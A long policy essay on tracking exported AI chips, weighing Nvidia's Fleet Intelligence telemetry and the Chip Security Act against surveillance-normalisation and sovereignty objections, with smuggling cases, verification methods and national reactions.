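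Nvidia has warned neoclouds to keep Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. That advice seems to conflict with eTeknix's summary, because a 49% limit would not avoid the licence requirement if even one Chinese customer triggered it. The limit may instead reflect a test based on who uses most of a data centre.

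To check a limit like this, an auditor needs to know each tenant's name, the country where it or its parent company is headquartered, and how much computing it received. For a neocloud with 10,000 GPUs, the auditor would have to confirm that Chinese clients used no more than 4,900 of them. That test depends on whether the limit refers to chips, hours or revenue, since a client that rents 3,000 GPUs around the clock can use more computing than one that rents 6,000 for a few hours a day.

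Fleet Intelligence does not collect tenants' names, so the operator would have to supply them from its contracts. The activity readings can show that 5,000 GPUs are working on one long training run, and the customer list would show which tenant is running it. Nvidia says that it is implementing the remote-access rules worldwide and wants Congress to write them into law. It has not said whether it will collect customer lists itself or leave that to the operators.

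### Who learns what

The table shows what each party would learn under Fleet Intelligence with its default settings (second column) and under the Act, following the June amendment (third column). The remote-access rules would also require operators to be ready to show customer information.

| Party | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sees the health, inventory and location of its own machines | Would probably learn whether its chips pass; may have to supply information for the registry |
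| Maker (Nvidia) | Stores the data of every enrolled GPU in its cloud; has not published which staff can view it | May run the checks and see the results; must answer Commerce's requests for registry information |
| Exporter, if not Nvidia | Receives nothing unless the operator shares it | May have to arrange checks and report failures, depending on Commerce's rule |
| BIS | Can see the identity and location of chips during an audit; access at other times is unclear | May receive reports of failed checks; may keep a record of every exported chip's location and end-user |
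| Tenant | Receives nothing unless the operator shares it, and may not know that the software is running | Has no right to notice; could appear in the registry if Commerce treats tenants as end-users |
| Host government | Has no role | Has no right to the data or to notice; Commerce must propose how its rules will work alongside local privacy and data-localisation laws |

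## Does required tracking make surveillance of computing normal?

A location check may reveal very little and still worry people because of what could follow it. Once every exported AI chip has to report where it is, a government or a chipmaker could ask it to report more, and operators who are used to reporting may not resist. The objection depends on four claims:

1. The channel that carries a chip's location also carries other data, or easily could.
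2. Once the channel exists, adding a purpose costs little.
3. Governments have reasons to add purposes.
4. No binding rule prevents them.

If all four claims are true, widespread monitoring of computing could arrive through a series of small steps, none of which seemed worth fighting at the time. Congress could make the last claim false by writing a rule, whether or not the other three are true.

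### Who makes the argument

No single critic sets out all four claims. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, puts the argument most bluntly, comparing the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip and to PRISM, the programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. CGTN has an obvious interest in discrediting a bill aimed at China. It also overstates the Clipper plan, saying that Washington wanted the chip in all electronic devices, when private buyers were free to refuse it.

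Nvidia has also cited the Clipper chip. In the company's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argued that GPUs should have neither kill switches nor backdoors. The argument is mainly about who controls a chip, and it does not rule out monitoring. Reber also wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

Civil-liberties groups have said little about the Chip Security Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) campaigned against the Clipper chip in the 1990s, but neither seems to have taken a prominent position on this bill. They may see it as a trade rule about industrial equipment, or they may not have looked at it closely. Most of the people making privacy arguments have a commercial or national interest in the outcome, and the groups with the most experience in this area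 have not publicly assessed those arguments.

### How much the channel carries

The first two claims are true of Nvidia's software but much weaker for a timed check alone. Fleet Intelligence already sends dozens of measurements from which an observer could estimate the size and timing of a training run. Anyone given access to those records for one purpose could use them for another without installing anything more.

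A timed check could be far narrower. If the firmware accepts only one short message and returns one signed reply, a government that wanted it to do more would need Nvidia to write and sign new code, and operators to install it. That would take time and attract attention. This second update would still be easier than the first, because a procedure for compulsory updates would already exist.

### From optional to required in a year

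The history of Fleet Intelligence is the best evidence for the critics. In December 2025 NVIDIA presented it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping GPUs healthy, which fitted Reber's distinction between optional software and backdoors. But an optional tool is of little use against smugglers because, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, operators can decline to take part.

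Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation wrote in May 2026 that the missing piece was "a mandatory, standardized requirement to use it". In November Nvidia imposed such a requirement, first on prospective partners in Southeast Asia and then on neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. After the first step, *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, noted that a tool for managing data centres had gained an additional use, keeping chips away from forbidden buyers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

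In less than a year, the tool acquired a new purpose and many operators lost their choice about using it, which is the kind of change the critics predicted. However, the requirement did not obviously expand the data the tool collects, and NVIDIA says the BIS audits are meant to verify identity and location. Location was also part of the plan from the start, since an NVIDIA official had described it to Reuters before the launch.

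No law required Nvidia to do any of this. The company acted under political pressure, with congressional hearings about to begin. A rule that limits only what BIS may collect would not limit what Nvidia demands in its contracts.

Supporters of tracking also sometimes cite existing monitoring to justify more, which is close to what critics mean by normalisation. Dorsey observes that people can follow a pizza or an Uber in real time, and asks why they can't do the same with the chips behind frontier AI. The CAIS Action Fund argues that if companies may monitor power patterns for profit, confirming that a chip is within a 50-mile radius is reasonable for national security. These are fair arguments for a location check, because someone who already makes a large disclosure has little reason to refuse a small one. But the same reasoning would equally support each further addition to the monitoring.

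### Reasons to ask for more

Governments and the researchers who advise them have openly discussed further uses. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that in October 2023 BIS asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models. The same paper groups location pings with two stronger mechanisms. One would cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, to stop anyone from combining enough of them for a frontier training run. The other would slow a chip down or turn it off when its licence expired. CNAS also expects that hardware could one day report how much computing a model used, or what type of data its developers trained it on.

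Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods developed for export controls could later help monitor international agreements on AI. They see this as an advantage because governments could test the methods before an agreement depended on them. A critic could cite the same passage as proof that tracking will expand beyond export controls.

The new rule on remote access creates a more immediate reason to monitor how chips are used. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that an operator may need a licence for chips it has already installed if it begins renting out a large share of their capacity to a Chinese-headquartered firm. A chip's use can therefore become illegal even if the chip stays in the same place. To enforce the rule, BIS needs to learn who is using the chips and how much.

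The controls may also come to cover more hardware. CNAS argues that as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach a given capability, so controls aimed at dangerous capabilities have to keep expanding.

Still, expansion isn't inevitable. The 2025 bill listed workload verification for study, but that item was gone by June 2026. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Act, wants each exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". A pass or fail result for each chip would be enough for that narrow aim.

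A new purpose for tracking may also be a good one. Monitoring a treaty on dangerous AI, for example, might be worth more than catching smugglers. The normalisation argument is strongest when a new purpose avoids the debate it would have faced if proposed on its own. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute thinks this has already happened with the first step. Dalton complains that attaching the Act to the defence bill is inhibiting debate, and that little research exists on the trade-offs of ping-based checks.

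The critics are right that the latest public text contains no binding rule. The June amendment doesn't list the permitted data or ban other uses of it.

### What supporters answer

Supporters say that "surveillance" is the wrong word because the subject is a machine in a data centre. Dorsey argues that companies would only have to detect and report possible diversion, without surrendering proprietary information or consumer data. CNAS says that a ping can confirm that a chip is not in China without revealing its precise location or anything about its use. Both points are correct for a well-designed ping, so a location check is not in itself spying on computing, but this doesn't resolve the worry about what could be added later.

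The CAIS Action Fund's reply that companies would hold the data has a similar limit. Company custody prevents a live government feed, but the government can still request the records. Under PRISM, US intelligence agencies used legal orders to obtain records that American technology companies already held. An Nvidia spokesperson said that regulators who wanted data would contact users directly, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). But that is only what Nvidia expects, and BIS could instead request the records from Nvidia while they are stored in its cloud.

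CNAS replies that refusing narrow technical checks might lead to more surveillance. Governments that can't reliably tell who has the chips apply blanket restrictions, and if those fail, they may resort to intrusive monitoring of AI developers and users. This is plausible, but it depends on governments being satisfied with the narrow check. The remote-access rule is a reason to doubt that they would be, because even a perfect location check couldn't enforce it.

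### Whose privacy?

The operator discloses the most. It is usually a company, so it is more concerned with commercial secrecy than with privacy in the ordinary sense. It may reasonably want to hide how many chips it has, where they are and how busy they are. Full telemetry exposes most of this information, but a country-level ping only a little.

A tenant's interest is in keeping its projects and plans secret. Pings reveal nothing about them, though activity readings and customer lists can.

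The Clipper comparison is weakest for the people whose data the chips process, such as hospital patients or chatbot users, because neither a ping nor Nvidia's telemetry contains their records. Someone who fears that the state will read their chatbot conversations has more reason to worry about the chatbot company's logs than about the location of its GPUs.

These distinctions are less clear for small owners. A consultant who owns one server with eight data-centre GPUs may be the operator, the tenant and the only user. A registry entry would then contain a person's name, an IP address would suggest roughly where that person works, and utilisation readings would show their working hours. European data-protection law protects individuals, including sole traders, but generally not companies.

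The June amendment leaves out gaming cards, so most individuals would escape the checks, but the checks could later be extended to those cards. CNAS notes that in 2023 the export rules began requiring permission to export certain consumer GPUs.

Exempting small owners completely would let smugglers split an order among a hundred shell companies, each below the limit. A better exemption would keep the location check for everyone and drop all other reporting for owners with only a few chips. BIS would learn almost nothing about how an owner lives or works from a pass or fail result on which country a chip is in.

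### Compared with sending an inspector

Anyone who judges pings intrusive has to consider what governments would do instead. Avellar and Grunewald rate each method by the access it requires. They call a method "invasive" if it needs direct entry to a company's premises or access to sensitive information about its operations, "relatively invasive" if it needs limited or remote access, and "not invasive" if it relies on information that is public or that the company already reports.

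| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Contracts, invoices and shipping records |
| Delay-based check | High | Not invasive | Which chip replied and roughly how far away it is |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | The chip itself |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | The server room, potentially all the time |
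| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Rooms, racks, serial numbers and inventory screens |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | The whole site, its rack map and its records |
| Audit of computing supplied | Medium | Relatively invasive | How much computing each customer used |

An on-site inspection collects a lot of data. Before the visit, the company would hand over its inventory, facility layout and shipping logs. Inspectors would then photograph the equipment and upload the pictures to a BIS database. A timed ping needs none of this, so the order of the ratings seems right.

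The ratings don't settle the normalisation argument, because they measure how much access a verifier needs, not how much it observes over time. On this scale, a camera that films a server room all year is intrusive only while someone installs it. A landmark server could check a chip every hour, while an inspector may come only once a year. The label "not invasive" also fits the definition poorly, since round-trip times aren't public and companies don't already report them. Avellar and Grunewald say the effectiveness ratings reflect their own judgement, without empirical tests.

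A CGTN commentary (2025) suggests putting trackers in shipments instead of "putting surveillance into the chip itself". A tracker would cover the journey, when a chip can't answer pings, but it would stop being useful as soon as someone unpacked the box. It would also usually be secret, which makes it an odd choice for people concerned about surveillance.

### Random return requests

Random return requests don't need a network connection, but they require a registry of chip owners. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners a day or two to send in those chips. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

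The method works by sampling. If a company has secretly moved a fraction *f* of its chips and BIS requests *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips in Malaysia and has sent 500 of them to China. A request for 60 chips would include at least one of the missing ones about 95% of the time. If the company had sent only 100, the same request would include a missing chip 45% of the time, and BIS would have to ask for about 300 chips to reach 95%.

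Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, and conclude that return requests would add only a small fraction to this work. That would be true of a few hundred requests spread over a million exported chips, where about 4,500 would fail each year anyway. But in the Malaysian example, a company with 10,000 chips would normally replace 45 a year, so a single request for 60 would more than double the work. BIS could lend replacement chips from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

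A smuggler with two days could also meet the deadline by bringing the chip back by hand, since a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier such as FedEx, but a courier knows only where it collected the parcel. The smuggler would still have to find the right chip among thousands, remove it from a working server and carry it over a border for every request.

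A returned chip reveals almost nothing about the work it did, because a GPU's memory loses its contents without power. The operator might worry more about what happened to the chip while it was away. Trying the scheme first in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, would limit the cost.

### The dummy servers

The Super Micro case shows that an intrusive inspection can still fail. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the company, including an executive and another senior employee. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that servers allegedly left the United States, passed through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and went on to China in unmarked boxes.

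To hide the gap, the defendants allegedly filled the Southeast Asian site with replica servers that did not work and put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on them. An inspector who compared the stickers with a list would have found no discrepancy. One defendant allegedly attended an inspection posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the names and credentials of company staff in advance, test whether the equipment runs, and look for signs of tampering on labels. They also suggest requesting an attestation from a powered-on chip. This would have exposed the replicas immediately, because a box without a GPU has no key to sign with. A remote check would also have exposed them, without anyone entering the building.

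However, an attestation during the visit isn't always enough. CNAS describes a reported case involving 2,400 chips, in which a smuggler's shell company installed the real hardware in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped it to China. Every chip would have passed an attestation during the inspection, so only a later check could have caught the move, and frequent checks would have given the smuggler less time to exploit. Much of a remote check's value comes from repetition, which makes it harder to combine good enforcement with little monitoring.

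### What happened to earlier identification schemes

In January 1999 Intel announced its new Pentium III processor would have a serial number that software could read. The number would help online shops recognise customers and help companies keep track of their computers. Privacy groups, including EPIC, called for a boycott. Within days Intel said it would ship the chips with the number switched off, and it left the feature out of the next generation. So public pressure can reverse a plan to identify hardware, at least when the objectors are also the customers.

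That pressure is much weaker with AI chips. Few people own one, and the chips already have permanent identities, which many customers want because attestation protects their data. Phones and computers have also acquired many other identifiers since 1999, so Intel's retreat did not stop devices from being identified.

The Clipper chip failed for a similar reason. Two federal agencies would have held the parts of each chip's key, and the government hoped buyers would accept this voluntarily. Few did, and by 1996 the government had given up on the chip. CNAS contrasts Clipper with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, a security module that restricts what software can run but also protects the user's data. The contrast shows that people will accept hardware controls if they benefit from them. An operator gains less from a location check, unless passing one makes chips easier to buy.

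Nvidia's customers can't refuse tracking as easily as telephone buyers refused the Clipper chip in the 1990s, so the market is unlikely to end an unpopular tracking requirement the same way. Nvidia's chips are scarce, and its customers have fewer alternatives than telephone buyers did. Infobae also reports that Nvidia this year removed half of the Asian companies it had pre-approved as buyers.

Ship transponders are probably the closest precedent. Since the end of 2004, international rules have required most large ships to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. The main purposes were to prevent collisions and help coastal authorities manage traffic. Websites soon began to publish the broadcasts. In December 2004 a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules, warned that publication could endanger ships, but the warning had little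 effect. Satellites later made it possible to follow ships across the open ocean.

Traders now use ship-tracking data to estimate oil flows, and campaigners use it to look for illegal fishing. American sanctions officials treat a transponder that stops transmitting as a warning sign. Some of these uses are valuable, but the original safety rule did not mention them.

A ship broadcasts to anyone with a receiver, while a chip would reply to a landmark server, so commercial websites could not collect chip locations the way they collect ship locations. Ship transponders support the claim that location data attracts new uses, and they also suggest that limiting who receives the data matters more than a warning issued after publication. The comparison is harder to dismiss when it comes to silence, because the June amendment would also make an unanswered check grounds for a report.

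### Limits that would answer the objection

A legal limit on how location data can be used would address the objection most directly. Congress could allow BIS and chipmakers to use location results only to detect illegal diversion, and require a new law for any other use. The limit would have to cover data that companies collect under their own contracts, because Nvidia introduced its requirement without a statute. It would also have to cover commercial uses such as setting prices.

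A promise to use tracking data for only one purpose is not enough, because existing law may allow other uses. Singapore's government said in 2020 that data from TraceTogether, its Covid contact-tracing system, would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it acknowledged that existing criminal law let the police demand the data. Parliament then restricted police access to serious crimes. Germany set a stricter rule when it introduced satellite tolls for lorries in 2005. The law barred any other use of the data, including seizure by the police. Under such a rule, investigators may have to ignore evidence of a serious crime. This drawback seems small for chips, because investigators could rarely solve a crime with a country-level pass-or-fail result.

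Limiting how long data is kept would reduce what anyone could misuse later. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for a year by default, but a country check would need to keep only the date of each chip's last pass. Records of failed checks could be kept until an investigation ended. BIS would be somewhat less able to reconstruct a smuggler's past movements after discovering a front company, but it could still tell roughly when each chip disappeared from the date of its last pass.

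Independent auditors would need to see who had opened the records, which agencies had requested them, and whether the firmware on chips in use matched the published version. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to check exporters, a system that doesn't yet exist. Those auditors would be poorly suited to check BIS, because they would depend on it for accreditation. The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, would be more independent. It could publish the number of checks, failures and requests for data without identifying any operator.

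An expiry date would force Congress to look at the results before renewing the tracking requirement. Such dates have a mixed record. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, ended the bulk collection in 2015 after Snowden's disclosures, and let the section lapse in 2020. Renewing the chip requirement should take a separate vote, or it could pass inside another defence bill with as little debate as Dalton complains of now. The law should also require chipmakers to remove the location code in their next firmware update after expiry, because otherwise the code would stay in the chips after the legal authority for it ended.

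## The sovereignty objection

Use limits, outside audits and expiry dates would all be American safeguards, and Congress could repeal any of them without asking anyone abroad. Even if they worked perfectly, the United States would still be checking equipment in other countries, and some governments object to that in itself.

The word "sovereignty" covers four different complaints in this debate:

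- **A foreign state learns about national infrastructure.** A complete chip registry would tell BIS how much advanced computing Malaysia has, and where.
- **A foreign company becomes a gatekeeper.** Nvidia can refuse to sell to an operator that won't install its software.
- **Foreign law reaches into domestic data centres.** A Malaysian company that moves its own servers from Johor to Shenzhen can break American law.
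- **Buyers can't check that a tracking function does nothing else.** They have to take the word of the company that wrote the code.

Some of these problems are older than location checks. US export law applied to chips abroad long before anyone proposed timing their replies, and Nvidia has always chosen its customers. The checks make the law easier to enforce and give Nvidia one more condition to impose on buyers. The loss of information and the need to trust unfamiliar code are newer problems.

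### China and the H20

China has pressed the objection hardest. On 21 July 2025 its Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, through which a manufacturer could turn on microphones or collect data. Two days later the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20. The US government had only just agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the CAC justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking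 chips and shutting them down remotely were mature.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that fines for a company that ignores security defects are capped at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat. The CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company within two months. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products.

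Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a remote way to access or control them. Within days it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

State media were not satisfied. According to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, the People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", and Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August officials had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work.

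China widened the restrictions in late 2025, when it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres to support domestic suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). In January 2026 it limited imports of the more powerful H200 to special cases such as university research. Experts disagreed over whether the motive was industrial policy, security or bargaining with Washington, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Approvals stayed slow, and Nvidia sold only small numbers of H200s in China (The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026)) before it stopped shipping them in November.

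China's public complaints changed over the same period. When BIS issued its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). China has also repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and two companion bills as attempts to weaponise trade and technology (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

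In 2025 the complaint was that American chips in China might be under American control, but in 2026 it was mostly that Chinese companies couldn't get enough American chips, including rented ones. A government can hold both views, since a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia isn't part of China's infrastructure. But the change suggests that the dispute was never only about backdoors.

### Is there a backdoor?

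No public evidence of a backdoor in the H20 has emerged. CPO Magazine found none when China made the accusation, and the official statements of 2026 added none. The CAC did not name the American experts it cited. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology, was sceptical because the announcement had so little detail, according to TBOverse's *China claims Nvidia built backdoor into H20 chip designed for Chinese market*, a repost of a Financial Times report.

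Neither of the CAC's two grounds shows that the chips secretly report their location or can be shut down remotely. Lawmakers were asking for tracking because exported chips didn't have it. The experts were probably American policy researchers who had argued that existing features, such as attestation, could support location checks. The H100 prototype showed they were right. But a chip that signs a reply to a request from software on its owner's server is not secretly reporting to anyone, and signing a reply doesn't make remote shutdown possible.

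Chinese laboratories have also had the H20 long enough to take it apart, and nobody has published a working backdoor. This is modest evidence that the chip has none, since publishing one would have been a triumph for Beijing. The evidence is only modest because an intelligence agency that found a backdoor might prefer to keep it secret.

Nvidia's denial is hard to check too. Most of its firmware is closed, and the company can later sign new firmware that behaves differently. No company could fully meet the People's Daily's demand for proof, because even a buyer who read every line of code would still have to trust that the chip runs that code and that its circuits contain nothing extra.

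A careful buyer can partly protect itself by putting the servers on a network that blocks all unapproved traffic. The chips then can't report their location or receive a shutdown order over an unapproved connection. The buyer would still be exposed to a shutdown triggered by a timer, or to messages hidden in permitted traffic.

After Nvidia previewed its location feature in December 2025, TRT World reported that security specialists thought a check could work without compromising the chip or customers' confidentiality. They are probably right if the check is well designed, but buyers would still need a way to confirm that Nvidia had shipped such a check. Nvidia has also said "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products". Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that statement because Nvidia openly advertises it, but this doesn't address the complaint that a foreign neocloud can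 no longer refuse the check.

### Malaysia and Singapore want more information

Malaysia's complaint is nearly the opposite of China's. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he had asked the United States for a list of the importing companies so that Malaysia could record them in a public registry and watch for re-exports. He has also asked Nvidia to be open about its buyers (*Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*).

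Malaysia's own rules leave a gap in its records. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* explains that companies need no licence to import AI chips, though since July 2025 they have needed a permit to export American ones. Smugglers don't apply for the permit, and without import records the customs service can't tell which chips have left the country.

Malaysia now plans to collect the data itself. In *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Johari describes a law requiring companies planning data centres to disclose who runs them, where they are and how many GPUs they bring in. Johari later narrowed the GPU declaration to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). In effect, the chips that companies must declare under Malaysian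 law would depend on US export policy.

The Malaysian government seems to object to the possibility that Washington and Nvidia know more about Malaysian data centres than it does, rather than to the chips being counted. The June amendment to the Chip Security Act would give it no right to the results of the location checks. Malaysia also has strong reasons to sound cooperative. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and new chips now need a US licence. Its ministers' statements may therefore differ from what they would say without that pressure.

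Singapore has a similar grievance. Its authorities said in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Its ministers had said in 2025 that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other states' unilateral export controls. A remote check would make the United States less dependent on Singapore's cooperation. Some in Singapore might find that convenient, though others might feel insulted.

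Operators have complained more about limits on their customers than about tracking. Nvidia's 49% limit on Chinese clients applies to new contracts, and its sales staff reportedly conveyed it only by word of mouth. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* quotes a Singapore-based provider as saying, "If strictly implemented, it will definitely hurt business." The verbal delivery is the strongest support for the gatekeeper complaint, because an operator can ask to see a government's rule or challenge it in court, but cannot do either with an unwritten instruction from the only supplier of the chips it needs.

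### Europe, the Gulf and India

Official reactions to Nvidia's requirement are harder to find elsewhere, partly because it was only five days old on 5 December. In Europe, the trade press has mostly asked practical questions. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) opens with the remark that control of Nvidia's GPUs will no longer stop at borders. TecnoAndroid lists issues that European cloud companies need Nvidia to settle, including telemetry transmission and audit paperwork.

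Investors seemed unworried. Shares in Nebius, a Dutch-based neocloud, and IREN, an Australian one, rose about 9% after the announcement (Moran, 2026, *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*). Share prices react to many things, so this shows at most that shareholders did not expect a disaster.

In January 2025 the European Commission objected to American chip rules over access, because the Biden administration had proposed limiting how many chips some member states could buy. In a joint statement with the United States that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The statement did not mention location checks, but they would be consistent with it.

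Gulf states have gone further. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies have close ties to their governments, so their acceptance of these conditions is a fair indication of what those governments will tolerate.

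*The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published by DQIndia, is the most prominent criticism to appear in India. It presents an argument by Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade group in Washington. Flynn calls foreign concerns about the security and privacy of American technology unfounded, but expects a tracking mandate to make them worse. His argument does not represent India's position.

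### Would the data break local law?

Personal-data law is unlikely to cover most of the data a location check needs, because the laws of the EU, Malaysia, Singapore and India protect people, and most of the GPUs belong to companies.

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. The provision is probably aimed at customers' data, and disclosing a chip's identity and country would rarely conflict with those laws. Disclosing customer lists or activity readings might, because both can contain trade secrets.

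The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers critical infrastructure, requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks from their suppliers. Sending a foreign supplier the hostnames and private addresses of a whole network is such a risk. The directive doesn't forbid it, but a regulator could reasonably ask the operator to justify it. Sending only a daily pass-or-fail result would be much easier to justify.

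China's Data Security Law is the most direct obstacle. It bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS enforces US export law, so a Chinese operator that answered a BIS audit without approval could be breaking Chinese law.

Private contracts may cause more trouble than any of these statutes. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators rent out only the building and power and may not know who ultimately uses the machines. Such an operator could confirm where a server is without breaching a confidentiality agreement, but couldn't name its user. Tan recommended a secure, confidential way for operators to report.

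### Sites that cannot answer

A registry can be as much of a problem as the landmarks for air-gapped data centres, which are deliberately cut off from outside networks. A defence ministry may treat even the number of its AI chips as a state secret, and listing them in an American registry would disclose that number.

Ordinary operators can have a milder form of the problem. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that many data centres have only intermittent internet access and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A missing reply is therefore poor evidence of smuggling.

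Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product Nvidia sells for sites with little or no connection. It lets customers check their GPUs on their own premises and keeps copies of Nvidia's reference values and certificate-revocation data there. Nvidia recommends it for air-gapped systems and for places with strict data-sovereignty rules.

This should stop Nvidia from receiving a request every time an operator checks a GPU, and so from building up a dated record of which chips are where. It also keeps attestation working if the connection to Nvidia goes down.

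It does much less to address the other complaints. Nvidia still issues the certificates and the reference values, and a customer needs an agreement with Nvidia to use the product. The copies go out of date, so a site could accept a stolen key until its next update. Most importantly, Nvidia's description does not mention location. The operator would be checking its own chips, which helps an operator worried about tampering but does not help BIS if BIS suspects the operator.

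BIS could send an air-gapped site a fresh random number on a disc and ask for the GPUs' signed replies on another. The replies would prove that the GPUs still existed and that someone had access to them, but not where the GPUs were. The exchange would take days, which would give a dishonest operator time to email the number to Shenzhen, have GPUs there sign it, and return their replies.

Air-gapped data centres have to be inspected in person. The Chip Security Act's June wording permits on-site audits, so these sites are not a reason to reject it, but they do raise the question of who the auditor should be. A cleared inspector from the host government could have the GPUs sign a random number during the visit and tell BIS only that the number of GPUs was correct. BIS would have to trust the inspector, which is easier when the host is the Netherlands than when it is a government BIS suspects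 of helping smugglers.

### Access in return for verification

Supporters of location checks reply that export licences have always carried conditions. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, and India accepted a less powerful one with safeguards to limit its use to weather forecasting and similar work. In the late 1990s Congress required officials to visit high-performance computers after their export to dozens of countries. By that standard, a ping that shows only the country where a chip is located is a light condition.

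The comparison is fair for chips sold under licence, but the old conditions applied to a few machines whose buyers had agreed to them in advance. Nvidia's requirement covers whole fleets, possibly including chips already installed, and is part of a company's sales terms. A foreign government can negotiate a licence condition with another government more easily than it can negotiate sales terms with a supplier.

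A more persuasive reply is that verification could allow sales that Washington would otherwise refuse. Suppose BIS thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a Malaysian buyer will divert its chips. It may well refuse the licence if it has no way to check where the chips are. With daily checks, it can approve a first shipment of 1,000 chips and allow the rest after six months of good results. A dishonest buyer could then divert at most 1,000 chips before losing future supply.

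Nvidia stopped shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after BIS's November rule, so a buyer there may have to choose between a chip with a location check and no chip. CSIS, which is otherwise critical of the Act, recommends voluntary verification in return for streamlined access. Verification would not be fully voluntary if buyers who declined it were refused chips, but many would probably still accept it.

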